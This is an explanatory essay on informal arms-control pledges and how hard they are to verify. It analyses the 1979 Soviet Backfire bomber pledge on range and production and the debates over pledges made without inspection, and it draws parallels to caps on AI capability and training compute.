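# Informal pledges and unverifiable capability limits, from the Backfire bomber to AI models

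## What capability limits, production limits and pledges are

In arms control, states agree to limit their own weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it broadly to include limits on research, development, production, fielding or use, and on single features of a weapon as well as the weapon itself. The best-known agreements are treaties that limit the number of missiles or launchers and rely on satellites, and later on inspectors, to count them. A smaller group relies only on a government's word. Some of those promises concern how good a weapon is, which is much harder to observe than how many there are. People now discuss similar promises for artificial intelligence (AI), where they worry about what a model can do, and satellites cannot photograph that because it lies in software.

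### What a limit can apply to

A capability cap limits what a weapon or an AI model can do. A promise not to give a medium-range bomber intercontinental range is a capability cap, and a promise not to train a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help would be one too. A production cap limits how many units, or how much of an input, a party makes in a given time, such as thirty bombers or a million AI chips a year. The Soviet pledge of 1979 on the Backfire bomber contained one of each.

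A pace pledge is a promise to keep capability growth below a stated rate. For a missile, that might mean adding no more than a tenth to its range in five years. For AI, it might mean that each year's best model will beat the previous year's by no more than an agreed margin on an agreed test. Checking such a pledge takes at least two measurements on the same scale, while checking a capability cap can take only one.

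The word "capability" can be misleading in this field. Edward Ifft, a retired State Department official, complained that any country with a developed drug industry has the capability to make biological weapons, so saying that a country has it sounds more dire than it should (Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*). He was referring to whole countries, whereas a capability cap limits what a particular weapon or model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way.

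A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by running data through it and adjusting these numbers until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A ceiling on training compute is therefore a production cap, since it limits an input and affects the finished model's abilities only indirectly.

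An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A leak has much the same effect, as when Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the forum 4chan. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what the model does. Because fine-tuning skips the expensive initial training, people who could never have built a model can modify one.

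A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance by giving it programming problems or a simulated network to attack. The result shows what the model managed under the test conditions, but it might have done more with better tools or more time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider evaluations as a way for governments to assure each other that AI progress is slow, as a pace pledge would require. They also list the obstacles: the examiner has to know that the model being tested is the real one, both sides have to keep their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. They judged the science on that last point to be still in its early stages.

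### Treaties, political commitments and unilateral statements

A government can take on any of these limits in several legal forms, and the form decides how it may get out again.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Under the convention's text, as held by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. If one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it, but must first notify the side in breach and, except in special urgency, wait three months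 for an objection.

In US domestic law, "treaty" means only an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. The far more numerous "executive agreements" bind the country without that vote. For either kind, a president's notice of withdrawal is valid in international law if it follows the agreement's terms. Whether the president may send that notice without Congress has long been disputed, at least for treaties the Senate approved, and the courts have declined to settle the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*.

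A political commitment is a promise between governments that does not bind them in international law. According to *Dealing with Iran* (2015), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, a state's motive for complying is that it promised, without the added authority of law. Diplomats mark the difference in their wording. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" where a treaty would use "shall", to call the governments "participants" instead of "parties", and, where useful, to add an explicit disclaimer.

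Any participant can leave a political commitment at any time without breaking international law, though the others may impose political consequences. In the United States, the president can withdraw alone. The standard example is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which the Obama administration treated as a political commitment and President Trump left in May 2018. Some observers, however, held that a later UN Security Council resolution had made parts of the deal legally binding. American law now also requires the secretary of state to submit the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" along with those of binding agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

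A unilateral statement, in which one government announces what it will or will not do, can be legally binding. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body that develops and codifies international law, concluded that a public declaration may create a legal obligation if it shows the will to be bound, comes from someone with authority to commit the state (such as a head of government), and is clear and specific. The leading case is France's 1974 statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Any doubt about the scope of a binding declaration is resolved in favour of the state that made it. The state cannot revoke the declaration arbitrarily, and the relevant factors include any terms on revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration, and how much circumstances have changed. Where the will to be bound is missing, as the International Court of Justice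 found in two cases in 1986, the statement creates no legal duty and the state can abandon it as freely as a political commitment.

In practice the two informal kinds overlap. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they left sea-launched cruise missiles out of its legal limits and covered them with commitments that officials called "politically binding". Ifft writes that such commitments are attractive because they are easier to negotiate, avoid a ratification fight, and supposedly need no rigorous checking. He disliked the label because the public notices the word "binding" and overlooks "politically", and he suggested returning to the older phrase "parallel unilateral statements". A pledge by an AI company differs from both because the company is not a state, so any force the pledge has must come from domestic law,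 contracts or the company's reputation.

### Observing, judging and making a breach costly

Ifft distinguishes between monitoring, verification and enforcement, jobs that different people do but that are often lumped together as "verifying" an agreement. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification is a judgment, made at the political level from that data, about whether a party is meeting the obligation. Enforcement uses incentives and penalties to discourage a party from breaking a limit. Much of the monitoring between the superpowers relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help.

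The dispute over a radar in Siberia shows how different these jobs can be. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one being built well inland, near Krasnoyarsk. Detecting it was easier than settling whether it broke the treaty, because Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and some people in the West believed them. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, think that the radar did break the treaty but had doubtful military value. They also note that the public accusation helped the Reagan administration to defend its own missile-defence programme, which was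 incompatible with the same treaty. The accusation was correct, but politics still had a good deal of influence on when and how loudly Washington made it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

The American-Soviet treaties set up commissions where the two sides could talk, and each side judged for itself whether the other was complying. As Podvig and Woolf explain, the treaties created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or punish a violator.

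Treaties with many members have more formal procedures, but they are not much easier to enforce. When states dispute a withdrawal or suspension under the Vienna Convention, most such disputes can go to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The UN Security Council can act against threats to peace, but it need not. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Council in 2003, and the Council had taken no action when Ifft wrote two years later. No world authority can be counted on to enforce treaties, any more than pledges. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway notes, in slides on the Council of Europe's website, that a state that breaks a binding agreement may face damage to its reputation and retaliation in kind, even when legal enforcement is unlikely. Breaking a pledge can bring both too. Legal form does add something, such as a recognised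 right to suspend one's own obligations and sometimes access to domestic courts.

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that his contemporaries spent too much effort on detecting violations and too little on how to respond to them. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose if caught. This argument depends on a distinction between restorative and punitive measures, which Roberts (2001) sets out in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly because a violator gains if it escapes notice and only breaks even if caught. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, for example by starting a military build-up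 that it cannot match. They deter better, but the injured side must pay for the build-up and accept the risks of a sharper arms race, so a violator may reasonably doubt that the injured side will carry them out.

### Degrees of unverifiability

No agreement is perfectly verifiable. From the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators aimed only to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. Paul Nitze, an adviser to the Reagan administration, defended a missile treaty in 1988 by telling the Senate he had high but not perfect confidence that it met this standard. A limit can fail to meet the standard in different ways, which the word "unverifiable" does not distinguish.

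A breach of a capability limit may be invisible. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a conventional one because the difference is in the code. Hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that a party to an agreement has not declared, poses the same problem for a production cap. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres.

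A breach may also be visible but ambiguous, so that people with the same evidence disagree about what it means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests. Seismic stations recorded the Soviet tests clearly enough, but estimating yield from the recordings was difficult, and Ifft thinks that some of the resulting accusations were unwarranted. Ambiguity can also help a violator avoid blame. After anthrax escaped from an illegal weapons facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some people in the West believed them.

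A breach may also become visible too late to matter. If the permitted and forbidden versions of a system differ only in software, a state can install the forbidden one after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Late discovery is a worse problem with an open-weight model, because other people already have copies by the time anyone discovers what the model can do.

Ifft observes that inspectors may learn enough to say that a state has broken a rule, but should be wary of certifying that it has complied, since they may have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Capability evaluations have the same problem, because passing a hacking test shows that a model has the skill, but a model that fails may still have it.

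A party can keep a promise that restrains nothing. Podvig and Woolf remark that some of the superpower treaties ratified forces that both sides would probably have built anyway. A promise restrains its maker only if the maker ends up with less capability than it would otherwise have had. The question is whether a promise can do this when the other side cannot confirm that the maker is keeping it.

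## The Soviet pledge on the Backfire bomber, 1979

On 16 June 1979, at a summit in Vienna, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a short written statement about the Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. In it, he pledged that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber the ability to attack the United States and would not build it any faster. Two days later the two men signed SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the statement was not part of it. Declassified records now show how well American intelligence could check the limits on the bomber's capability and production.

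### Why the bomber stayed outside SALT II

An American satellite first photographed the Backfire in August 1969, at an aircraft factory in Kazan. The bomber had two engines and wings that could swing back for supersonic flight. Its designers meant it for medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers, and nobody in Washington doubted that it could do both. The dispute was over whether it could also bomb the United States, and whether that ability should make it count toward the treaty's ceiling.

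Colonel Stephen Croker of the US Air Force traced this quarrel in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980), written for a State Department seminar while the Senate was still considering the treaty. He reports that Paul Nitze, then the Pentagon's representative on the American delegation, tried to raise the Backfire in 1973 and that Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. Their joint statement did not mention bombers by name, and Kissinger told reporters straight afterwards that the Backfire would not count toward the limit. Senator Henry Jackson wanted about fifty Backfires counted because the plane might reach the United States on a one-way mission.

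The American delegation listed the Backfire as a heavy bomber in its draft treaty of March 1975. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, had told the chief negotiator that he doubted this would work but to "try it anyway". The Soviet draft left the aircraft out, and the two sides did not settle the matter until the 1979 summit.

There were two obstacles to counting the Backfire. Under a fixed ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap another missile or bomber for every Backfire that counted. Moscow could also respond by raising the issue of American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. For years, Soviet negotiators had wanted these "forward-based systems" included in the totals. They gave up that demand at Vladivostok, according to a summit history in the Reagan Library. State Department officials thought the United States would lose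 more by reopening the subject than it could gain on the Backfire. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber*, a critical paper of April 1978, also linked the two issues.

American strategic bombers depended heavily on tanker aircraft, which the United States wanted to keep out of the talks, so its first estimates of the Backfire's range assumed no refuelling. Under Carter, the Pentagon's civilian leaders cared more about protecting the American cruise missile than about limiting the Backfire. By then Brezhnev had personally assured two administrations that the plane was not a heavy bomber, and American officials did not expect him to take that back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept insisting that it be counted as one and became isolated.

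SALT II avoided the problem by naming the current heavy bombers. The State Department's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) lists the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev for the Soviet side. Future types would count if they could do a heavy bomber's job as well as the listed ones could. The Backfire was already in service and was not on the list, so it did not count as a heavy bomber.

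The treaty itself counted any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres as a heavy bomber, so fitting such missiles to the Backfire would have brought it under the ceiling. In July 1986 a British defence minister told Parliament that there was no evidence of long-range cruise missiles on the aircraft (Hansard, 1986).

### The statement and the replies

Brezhnev first gave his assurance orally, to Ford at Helsinki in July 1975. Six months later Kissinger offered to let the Soviet Union have 275 Backfires until 1982, in a package that also limited American cruise missiles, but the two governments could not agree on it. In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested a letter. American officials drew up twelve assurances they wanted in it. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, reportedly found them so ridiculous that he left his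 deputy to discuss them.

In April 1978 Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on forward basing and restrictions on training. Gromyko rejected parts of this. Vance did not ask for a ban on upgrades to range and payload, because he was unsure the United States could verify one. The eventual statement included the production limit and a promise about range, but no explicit ban on forward basing.

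In the statement, the Soviet Union called the Tu-22M a medium-range bomber and said it did not intend to give the aircraft an intercontinental capability. It would not increase the plane's radius of action, the distance it can fly out and still return, enough to reach targets in the United States. The version Gromyko had given Vance during the negotiations, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, also ruled out providing this ability "in any other manner", including in-flight refuelling. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) reproduces the pledge not to increase the production rate "as compared to the present rate".

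The text gave no figure for the present production rate, and Gromyko did not want to supply one. Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that the Soviet side offered not to contradict a number if the Americans named one in their reply. Gromyko also said he was passing on the production promise only "as a matter of information", a phrase that Vance could not find in his records of earlier meetings.

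At Vienna, Brezhnev read the statement aloud, and Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was thirty aircraft a year. Gromyko refused to answer. The argument went on until the next day, when Carter complained that he had come in good faith, believing the matter settled. Brezhnev then threw up his hands and confirmed the figure of thirty, calling it another Soviet concession.

The treaty documents on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1979) record that Brezhnev confirmed the rate would not exceed 30 a year. They also record Carter's reply that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of the commitments in the statement, and considered carrying them out to be "essential to the obligations assumed under the Treaty".

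Carter's reply tied an informal promise to a formal treaty. If the Soviet Union broke the promise, the United States could say that its reason for accepting the treaty was gone. State Department officials told Croker that they did not need Soviet agreement on this point, because the United States had taken a position on thirty bombers a year and would leave the treaty if the Soviet Union built more. Carter had also told Gromyko in September 1978 that the United States reserved the right to build a comparable bomber. That threat was weaker, since most of the people Croker spoke to around the Senate Armed Services Committee thought the United States would never build one.

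It was less clear whether the Soviet Union regarded itself as legally bound. Brezhnev certainly had the authority to commit his country, and a limit of thirty bombers a year was specific enough to be binding, but it was doubtful that the Soviets intended to be bound, since their officials had called the statement a gesture of "good will". The State Department told senators that the statement was a valid contract. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was not convinced, and in November 1979 it proposed making ratification conditional on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. The Senate never ratified the treaty, so the condition never took effect. By 1985 the American government itself was calling the statement a political commitment.

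Senators had a more basic objection to the promise on range. American agencies already believed that the Backfire had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States, and it had carried a refuelling probe since its first production version. The Soviet Union was therefore promising not to give the plane an ability that the Americans believed it already had. In a draft report, the majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee called the promise false and "an assurance that does not assure". They also complained that, under the agreement, the Soviet programme could continue much as analysts had expected it to without one.

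Carter had tried at Vienna to make the promise firmer by saying that any significant upgrade to the aircraft's range or payload would be inconsistent with it. The Soviets replied that unilateral American interpretations did not bind Moscow. So the two governments left Vienna having agreed on a production number but not on a figure for the aircraft's range, even its range at the time.

### Estimating range from photographs

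During the talks, the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov suggested that the American general Edward Rowny try flying a Backfire from the Soviet Union to Cuba without refuelling, and promised flowers for Rowny's widow. The Americans were unlikely to get a Backfire to test, so their analysts had to work out its range without access to one.

American analysts estimated the Backfire's range starting from satellite photographs. By the mid-1970s the best American satellites could pick out details smaller than 30 centimetres, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. Interpreters could measure the width of the fuselage and check their results against aircraft of known size on the same airfield, such as the Tupolev-95. They estimated the internal volume from the outer dimensions and their knowledge of how engineers lay out aircraft, then estimated how much of that volume could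 hold fuel. To calculate the range from the fuel, they had to assume how efficient the engines were and how the crew would fly.

Engineers use a standard formula for the last step:

range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ specific fuel consumption) × ln(take-off weight ÷ landing weight)

The lift-to-drag ratio measures how efficiently the airframe flies. Specific fuel consumption is the fuel an engine burns each hour per unit of thrust. Photographs helped mainly with the weights on the right, because they gave analysts some idea of the fuel load. They helped much less with the terms in the first bracket. An aircraft's shape from above suggests how much drag it has, but a photograph doesn't show how much fuel its engines burn.

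Even the fuel load was uncertain. Croker's table of technical data, taken from published reference works, gives 150,110 pounds of fuel, or about 68 tonnes, and a maximum take-off weight of 270,000 pounds. A Tupolev fact sheet that became available in 1992 put the fuel at 54 tonnes. Taking away the extra 14 tonnes and leaving everything else in the formula unchanged shortens the range by about 15 per cent, or some 800 nautical miles on an estimate of 5,400.

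Range also depended on how the bomber was flown. A bomber that cruises high and below the speed of sound goes much farther than one that flies low to avoid radar or makes a supersonic dash. The Backfire's swing wings and pointed shape suggested that it was meant to fly low or supersonic, but the Air Force reasoned that a crew attacking the United States could stay high and subsonic.

For the first few years, estimates of the Backfire's maximum range agreed fairly well, at roughly 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles. The CIA then commissioned new studies, including one from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, and arrived at a much lower estimate. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put the range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, while the Air Force put it at 5,400.

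Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why the CIA disagreed with two American aircraft companies, the Royal Air Force and his own technical staff. The CIA office in charge replied that the earlier studies all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines resembled an improved version of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that the aerodynamics were the best possible at take-off and in cruise. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence, because four organisations that start from the same assumptions will tend to reach the same answer even if those assumptions are wrong. The CIA had new intelligence that contradicted the assumptions. Its exact nature is still secret, but it seems to have included pictures showing the landing gear and may have included radio signals from test flights.

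A US Navy intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 called the evidence inconclusive and the methods exceedingly complex. He wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

Institutional interests probably influenced which assumptions people found natural. A longer-ranged Backfire made a better case for American air defences, while a shorter-ranged one made SALT II easier to conclude, and newspapers accused the CIA of slanting its work to suit the administration. In a second-hand account given decades later, the British aviation writer Bill Sweetman said a McDonnell Douglas engineer had told him that Keegan threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless its team changed its numbers. The intelligence scholar Robert Clark offered a less sinister explanation. He thought analysts had expected a new intercontinental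 bomber and read the evidence to fit. He noted that an American plane of that size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers burned more fuel.

In the late 1970s, Sweetman and a colleague at the magazine *Flight International* had made their own estimate of the bomber's fuel capacity. They enlarged and traced a grainy published photograph and drew plans from it. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel, and that tanks too far forward would upset the aircraft's balance as they emptied. Their estimate was 50 tonnes, within 8 per cent of the figure Tupolev later gave. They had far worse pictures than either side in Washington, but came close by considering where a designer could put the fuel.

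After the Cold War the range turned out to be about 3,700 nautical miles, according to The Space Review. That was between the CIA's low and high estimates, and the Air Force had overestimated it by nearly half. The manufacturer's figures are not entirely consistent, however. Tupolev claimed a radius of only 2,200 kilometres for the early models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)*. Air Power Australia's *Backfire* recounts a mid-1990s conversation with Boris Levanovich, who had led the redesign that produced the later Tu-22M3. He insisted that it had a combat radius of 4,000 kilometres with three heavy missiles. That is a round trip of about 4,300 nautical miles, slightly more than the CIA's highest estimate. The two claims concern different models and perhaps different loads, and a designer may well overstate his own aircraft's performance, so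 they do not support the Air Force's estimate.

The Soviet Union first sent the redesigned Backfire to its air bases in 1981, two years after promising not to extend the bomber's radius enough to reach the United States. If Levanovich was right, the new model flew considerably further than the old one. This raises the question of whether the Soviet Union broke its promise, which depends on the same dispute over whether the bomber could reach the United States.

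Better measurement alone would not have ended that argument, because nobody had agreed what range made a bomber intercontinental. For land-based missiles, SALT II set the threshold at 5,500 kilometres, or about 2,970 nautical miles. Even the lowest CIA estimate of the Backfire's range was well above that, but a bomber, unlike a missile, normally has to return. The same aircraft with the same range was a medium bomber if its crew was to return to base and an intercontinental one if it was to land in Cuba. The 1979 statement did not settle whether the Backfire's capabilities against the United States were "marginal", as the CIA and the State Department had judged in the intelligence estimate of December 1976, or "significant", as the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged in the same estimate.

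### Counting the aircraft

Production was much easier to watch, because the Soviet Union built every Backfire at one factory in Kazan and kept the planes outdoors on airfields that American satellites photographed regularly.

By 1983 some people in American intelligence suspected that output had gone above thirty a year. Analysts at the CIA's National Photographic Interpretation Center re-examined the pictures to check. They used only photographs from the weeks around midsummer, when coverage was best, to count every Backfire at the factory, the test centres, and the training and operational airfields on 15 July of each year. They also kept track of aircraft that had crashed or burned. The increase from one July to the next gave them the year's production.

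| Twelve months to mid-July | Backfire B | Backfire C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 17 | – | 17 |
| 1977 | 16 | – | 16 |
| 1978 | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 1979 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 1980 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 1981 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| 1982 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| 1983 | 13 | 17 | 30 |

In the four years after the pledge, the factory made 122 aircraft, an average of 30.5 a year. The analysts were highly confident that it had made at least 30 in each of those years, and did not believe it had made more than 31 in any. That left an uncertainty of one aircraft a year, whereas the best American estimates of the bomber's range had differed by more than a thousand miles.

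Brezhnev had said the rate would not exceed thirty a year, but in two of the four years the count was 31. The one extra aeroplane could still matter if anyone wanted to make an issue of it. Senator Carl Levin had worried in 1979 about whether 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would be grounds for leaving the treaty.

The pledge did not define when the year began or when a bomber counted as produced, and at least six Backfires were standing at Kazan without engines in the summer of 1983. Moving the annual count by a few weeks could shift an aircraft from one year to the next, but it would not remove the excess over the whole four years, when 122 aircraft were counted against the 120 that thirty a year allows. The Soviet Union probably went slightly over the limit, though two extra bombers in four years made no military difference.

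The baseline is harder to defend. The factory built only 22 Backfires in the twelve months before the pledge. If that was the "present rate", production then rose by almost 40 percent. But the factory had built 31 in the year before that, and production did not rise above that rate.

The analysts thought both years were unusual. A parts shortage may have delayed some aircraft from 1976–77 to the following year, and the factory was probably retooling for the new C model in 1978–79. Production averaged 23 aircraft a year over those three years, so thirty was close to the most the factory had ever built in a year. Carter's insistence on a number made the promise checkable, but it also meant accepting a generous limit.

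It is therefore hard to say that the pledge held production down. Output stayed remarkably flat for four years, either because planners were working to a limit of thirty a year or because the Kazan factory could not build many more. Output there never rose much above that figure. Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the Ford administration brought in to challenge the CIA, predicted 500 Backfires by 1984, but photo-interpreters had counted only 253 by July 1983. The forecast was poor and cannot show what the Soviet Union would have built without the pledge, because it required about sixty aircraft a year from 1977 on, twice what the factory achieved in its best year before the pledge.

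The limit on numbers also let the Soviet Union replace the B model with the C. In 1982–83 more than half of the new aircraft were Cs, and analysts knew about the change because they could recognize the C by its air intakes and nose. Each C counted as one of the thirty aircraft allowed a year, just as a B did, however much further it could fly.

### Arctic bases and the findings of 1985

The Reagan administration reviewed the pledge as part of a wider case against Soviet behaviour. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive of 20 December, now partly declassified, discusses the bomber's range and production separately. The public report, *Soviet noncompliance*, also has a separate heading for each.

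The charge about range arose because the Soviet Air Force temporarily moved some of its Backfires to Arctic bases, closer to North America, in 1983, 1984 and 1985. The administration judged this "inconsistent" with the political commitment not to give the Backfire the capability to strike targets in the United States. It called the deployments a cause for concern and continued careful monitoring. In the same directive, the administration used stronger language about the Soviet SS-25 missile, which it flatly called a violation. Censors have blacked out much of the text of the other findings on the bomber's range and missiles.

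The declassified text gives the production limit, 30 aircraft a year, but no finding on whether the Soviet Union had kept to it. The following July the British government still put output at about 30 a year. The question lapsed after that. Reagan had ended American observance of SALT II in May 1986, and the next compliance review, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, omitted all SALT II issues, including the Backfire.

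The Arctic finding is odd because it didn't require any change to the aircraft. The argument for it is that a bomber's ability to hit a target depends on where it takes off. Moving a base a thousand miles closer helps as much as adding fuel for another thousand miles. If Gromyko's earlier wording is a guide, the promise also covered more than the aircraft itself, since "in any other manner" could easily include a change of airfield.

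The negotiating history suggests the opposite. The Carter administration had wanted an explicit restriction. Its chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, told a House committee in July 1977 that the restraints under discussion would rule out Arctic deployment, and in spring 1978 Vance asked for a ban on forward basing. The 1979 statement contained no such ban. It is hard to argue that the statement's general wording included a specific restriction that one side had requested and failed to get.

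Soviet naval Backfires had also been using the same Arctic bases since 1975. If being there gave an aircraft the forbidden capability, the fleet already had it when Brezhnev made his promise. Keeping the Backfires further south in peacetime would have made a surprise attack harder to prepare and a build-up easier to notice, but it would not have reduced what the aircraft could do in a war, because a bomber can fly to an Arctic airfield in a few hours.

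The deployments are better evidence about intentions. The Soviet side had said that it did not intend to give the plane an intercontinental role, and three years of practice in the Arctic gave some reason, though a weak one, to doubt that. According to the 1976 intelligence estimate, before assigning many Backfires to attacks on the United States, the Soviet Union would almost certainly improve their performance or build compatible tankers. Either step would have been stronger evidence, but satellites showed no such build-up of tankers.

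### The declaration that accompanied START I

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, they left the Backfire out of the treaty's legal limits, as they had in SALT II, and Moscow again made a separate declaration about the bomber.

The Space Review also reports that, under an arms control agreement reached after the disputes of the 1970s, the Soviet Union promised not to fit the aircraft with refuelling probes. A probe is mounted on the nose, so an interpreter with a good enough photograph can see whether it is there without knowing the aircraft's fuel consumption or flight profile. A promise about probes restricts only one way of extending the aircraft's reach and does not cover its fuel tanks, engines or bases. By then the production pledge had little left to restrain, because the factory stopped making Backfires in 1993, after building just under 500.

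## Two opposed views on promises without inspection

American arms control specialists argued for decades about whether promises like Brezhnev's were worth having. Some believed that two rivals could restrain each other without a treaty or inspectors, as long as each expected that if it abandoned restraint, the other would too. Sceptics replied that a promise nobody can check restrains only the side that meant to keep it. Both positions fit the same simple model of a repeated bargain and differ mainly in their assumptions about the chance of detection and the gains from cheating.

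### The case for pledges

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, set out the case for promises without inspection in an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of Daedalus. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union had not tested nuclear weapons for some time, although they had signed no agreement and had no right to inspect each other. Schelling admitted that Americans could not be sure the Soviets had kept to the moratorium, but he thought they probably had, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Both sides were giving up improvements, and each would probably start testing again if the other did. He considered this prospect the main sanction behind any arms agreement, signed or not.

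If Schelling was right, signing an agreement adds less than people suppose. He suggested that a government could start restraining itself in some way and let its rival know that it would continue only if the rival did something comparable. He thought the superpowers already behaved this way in several areas. Their patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. None of this required trust, and he thought that pretending to trust each other would make it harder for the two sides to see what they had in common.

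Later research on wartime conduct gives this some support. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to whether armies obeyed the laws of war. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always followed. But Morrow studied how states used their weapons, and most of Schelling's examples were also about use, as he pointed out himself. Limits on capability can be harder to check, because a bomber that crosses a line shows up on radar but a bigger fuel tank may not change how the bomber looks.

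Schelling also thought that an unwritten limit had to be simple. If neither side spells out the terms, each has to infer the limit from the other's behaviour, so the limit should mark a difference in kind. A halt to all nuclear tests was more likely to work than a halt to tests above some chosen size. A cap on a bomber's range and a pace pledge are both matters of degree, so by this reasoning both would work poorly if left unwritten. Brezhnev did put his promise in writing, but the part about range still defined no limit that both governments could recognise.

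Informal pledges also require the two sides to understand each other better. Parties to a treaty can disagree about motives and still follow the text, but without a text, a government has to understand what its rival is doing and what that rival expects in return. Schelling doubted that the American bureaucracy and Congress could keep to one coherent policy and convey it to a suspicious enemy, but he thought it was worth trying.

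In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson explained why governments often choose informal agreements. They avoid a ratification fight, can be reached quickly and quietly, and are easy to change or drop later. Governments use them even for serious matters, as the two superpowers did to end the Cuban missile crisis. Lipson also cites the State Department's announcement in March 1981 that the United States would not undercut the unratified SALT II treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. The announcement was only a brief public statement, but the administration then argued about the policy for more than a year before President Reagan confirmed it.

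A government may make a promise only because it can easily withdraw, although an easy exit is usually considered a weakness. If it does not know where a technology is heading, it may accept a limit it can drop in a year but refuse one that would bind it for ten. Lipson adds that informal agreements raise fewer expectations than treaties and so are less likely to dupe the naive (full article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2006).

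Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the idea official backing in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984). He urged patience with treaties, since the Limited Test Ban Treaty had taken eight years and SALT II almost seven. Alongside treaties, he proposed that each side adopt parallel policies that reduced its nuclear weapons or made a first strike less tempting. He expected this to bring concrete results sooner than a treaty would. The two governments would consult each other about these policies and announce them, but would not necessarily sign anything. He cited as a precedent a 1933 speech in which Winston Churchill preferred private exchanges between governments, such as "If you will not do this, we shall not have to do that", to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

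Adelman also argued that formal negotiations could keep weapons in service, because governments held on to obsolete ones to strengthen their bargaining position. NATO had decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons, and he thought this would never have happened if it had depended on a treaty. Quiet talks could also continue when more prominent ones broke down. Moscow suspended the main arms talks at the end of 1983 but kept up its little-publicized, twice-yearly discussions with Washington on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

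He expected conservatives to fear that only the United States would show restraint, and liberals to suspect a devious way of killing arms control. He answered the liberals that parallel policies would supplement treaties, not replace them. The New York Review of Books noted that the published article and another in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* looked like a campaign for a new approach, shortly before the American and Soviet foreign ministers met in January 1985. The argument came from an administration that wanted to change the terms of debate, though that does not make it wrong.

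### Intelligence that states would gather anyway

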